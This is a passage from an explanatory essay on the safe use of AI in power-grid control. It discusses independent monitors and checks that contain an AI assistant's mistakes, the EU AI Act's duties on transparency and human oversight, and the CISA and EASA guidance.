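These designs also have drawbacks. In the screening design, suppose the AI and the existing software each miss 10% of future overloads and give false alarms in 5% of hours without an overload. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 1% of overloads but give false alarms in almost 10% of hours without one. If both use the same weather forecast, they may miss the same overloads, which would reduce the benefit. In the sepsis design, the AI can still mislead people by leaving out the test that matters. Buijsman acknowledges that clinicians must still be able to choose tests themselves.

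The assistant for the overloaded line doesn't fit this pattern, because its output, "make this switch", is itself the decision. Buijsman doesn't rule out such a system. If it leads to better results despite the difficulties with reliance and correction, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. An operator who simulates the switch can also use the simulated flows to explain the decision, without knowing why the assistant suggested it.

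### Independent limits

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, distinguish making an AI safe from using it safely. People can use an AI safely without showing that the AI is safe, as long as something independent keeps its mistakes from doing harm. For example, nuclear plants have systems that shut down the reactor when a measurement passes a limit, and railway signals turn to "stop" when the equipment detects certain faults.

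For example, AI can control a car's speed in traffic if a separate system with radar and simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI behaves oddly, the separate system will intervene more often. That makes the car less reliable but not unsafe, and engineers need much less evidence to accept a reliability problem than a safety problem.

Winther and Fredriksen propose two designs for adding AI to a plant that already has conventional control software. In both, a monitor tracks the plant's state and repeatedly selects either the AI or the conventional software to control the plant.

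If the plant also has an independent safety system, the monitor's job is to keep the AI from triggering it too often. Engineers then have to show only that the AI and the monitor can't interfere with the safety system.

If there is no such system, the monitor and the old software must keep the plant safe between them. Engineers have to show that:

- the monitor will hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe
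- the old software can keep the plant safe from that point
- neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old software fail

The AI can remain a black box in both designs and can even keep learning while it runs. But without an independent safety system, safety depends on how fast the plant changes. Detecting a problem, handing over control and recovering must together take less time than the AI's mistake takes to become dangerous.

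### Limits for the overloaded line

Stopping a train or a reactor usually makes it safe, but a power grid has no equally simple safe state. A relay protects an overloaded line by disconnecting it, which may itself start a cascade of failures, so the existing protection isn't enough to contain a bad switching decision.

A better limit would be the compulsory check mentioned earlier, a program that blocks any switch that would overload a line. If the assistant found no acceptable switch, the operator would reduce the power plant's output instead. Since that takes four minutes, the program would have to stop waiting for the assistant 11 minutes into the original 15.

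An automatic check would also help in the five-minute emergency, which is too short for the operator to run their own simulation. If the check took ten seconds, there would be enough time left for either remedy.

The check has to be independent of the assistant. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the check catches 98% of the wrong ones, so one gets through. If ten of the 50 are wrong because of a faulty measurement that the check also uses, it misses all ten and about one of the other 40, so about 11 wrong recommendations get through.

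An explanation is still useful here. If it shows engineers that the assistant depends heavily on one measurement, they can give the check a second source for that value. Explanations can also help engineers see why the program blocks so many switches at one substation. The assistant will sometimes be at fault, but the limit may also be too strict. Winther and Fredriksen warn that a monitor of this kind discards any output that breaks its rules, even one that is better than what conventional software would have produced.

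The operator needs a much simpler explanation, such as "Blocked: the southern line would carry 365 of 350 megawatts". This is easy to make faithful because it comes from the program's own rule. However, Winther and Fredriksen leave human behaviour out of their analysis, and operators who know that a program checks every switch may look less carefully for dangers it doesn't cover.

### What European law requires

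The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats some AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. This category includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The main duties that bear on explanation are:

- **Transparency (Article 13).** The company that supplies the system must make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output.
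- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much.
- **Records (Articles 12 and 26).** The system must log events automatically, and the company that uses it must normally keep the logs for at least six months.

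These duties don't require operators to trust the system, and the warning about automation bias concerns relying on it too much. But awareness of this bias may be a weak safeguard, since some students on the simulated spacecraft didn't check even when explicitly told to.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it excludes critical infrastructure. A household that loses power because of an AI system's advice can't use the article to demand an explanation.

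None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

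Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, covering how suppliers manage quality, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026).

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance or better performance, where these don't concern safety. But an AI system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

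This makes the status of the grid assistant uncertain. A supplier might describe it as a tool for reducing the cost of congestion, but a regulator could answer that a bad switch may black out a hospital. If an independent program blocks every dangerous switch, the supplier can argue more convincingly that a failure of the assistant wouldn't endanger anyone. Independent limits could therefore reduce a supplier's legal duties as well as the danger, although courts have yet to decide such a case.

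Suppliers of most high-risk AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, without an outside body. The Act requires them to manage risks and document their tests, which provides a kind of proof, but a regulator might not examine it before the system is installed in a control room.

### Guidance for industrial control and aviation

The guidance from CISA and its partners isn't law, but it covers the same kinds of equipment and is more specific about how to run it. The guidance recommends that owners test AI away from live equipment, set thresholds at which control returns to conventional systems, and train staff to check the AI's outputs against other sensors or their own senses. It warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it.

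CISA also encourages operators to ask for a clear account of how the AI reaches its decisions, but says it is "an open question" whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology. Operators therefore have good reason to put the thresholds and conventional backups in place first, since these work even if the explanations are wrong.

Aviation has its own safety law, and most of the AI Act doesn't apply to it directly. When the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA's 2024 concept paper already separates explanations for users during operation from those for developers, certification staff and accident investigators. It also allows for cases where people can't understand a system's inner workings well enough, and other measures must then limit the remaining risk.

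The table compares what the three sets of documents seek.

| | Trust | Oversight | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A general aim is to promote "trustworthy" AI | People must be able to interpret, override and stop the system | Suppliers must test, document and assess it |
| CISA | A listed benefit of involving operators | A human should be involved in critical actions | Owners should test it and set limits for safe behaviour |
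| EASA | One reason for giving users explanations | Users need relevant information at the right time | Developers need evidence about how they trained and tested it |

All three mention trust, but none sets a level that operators must reach. A log that lets investigators reconstruct a bad switch would help a supplier meet the AI Act's requirements, but higher scores on a trust questionnaire would not.
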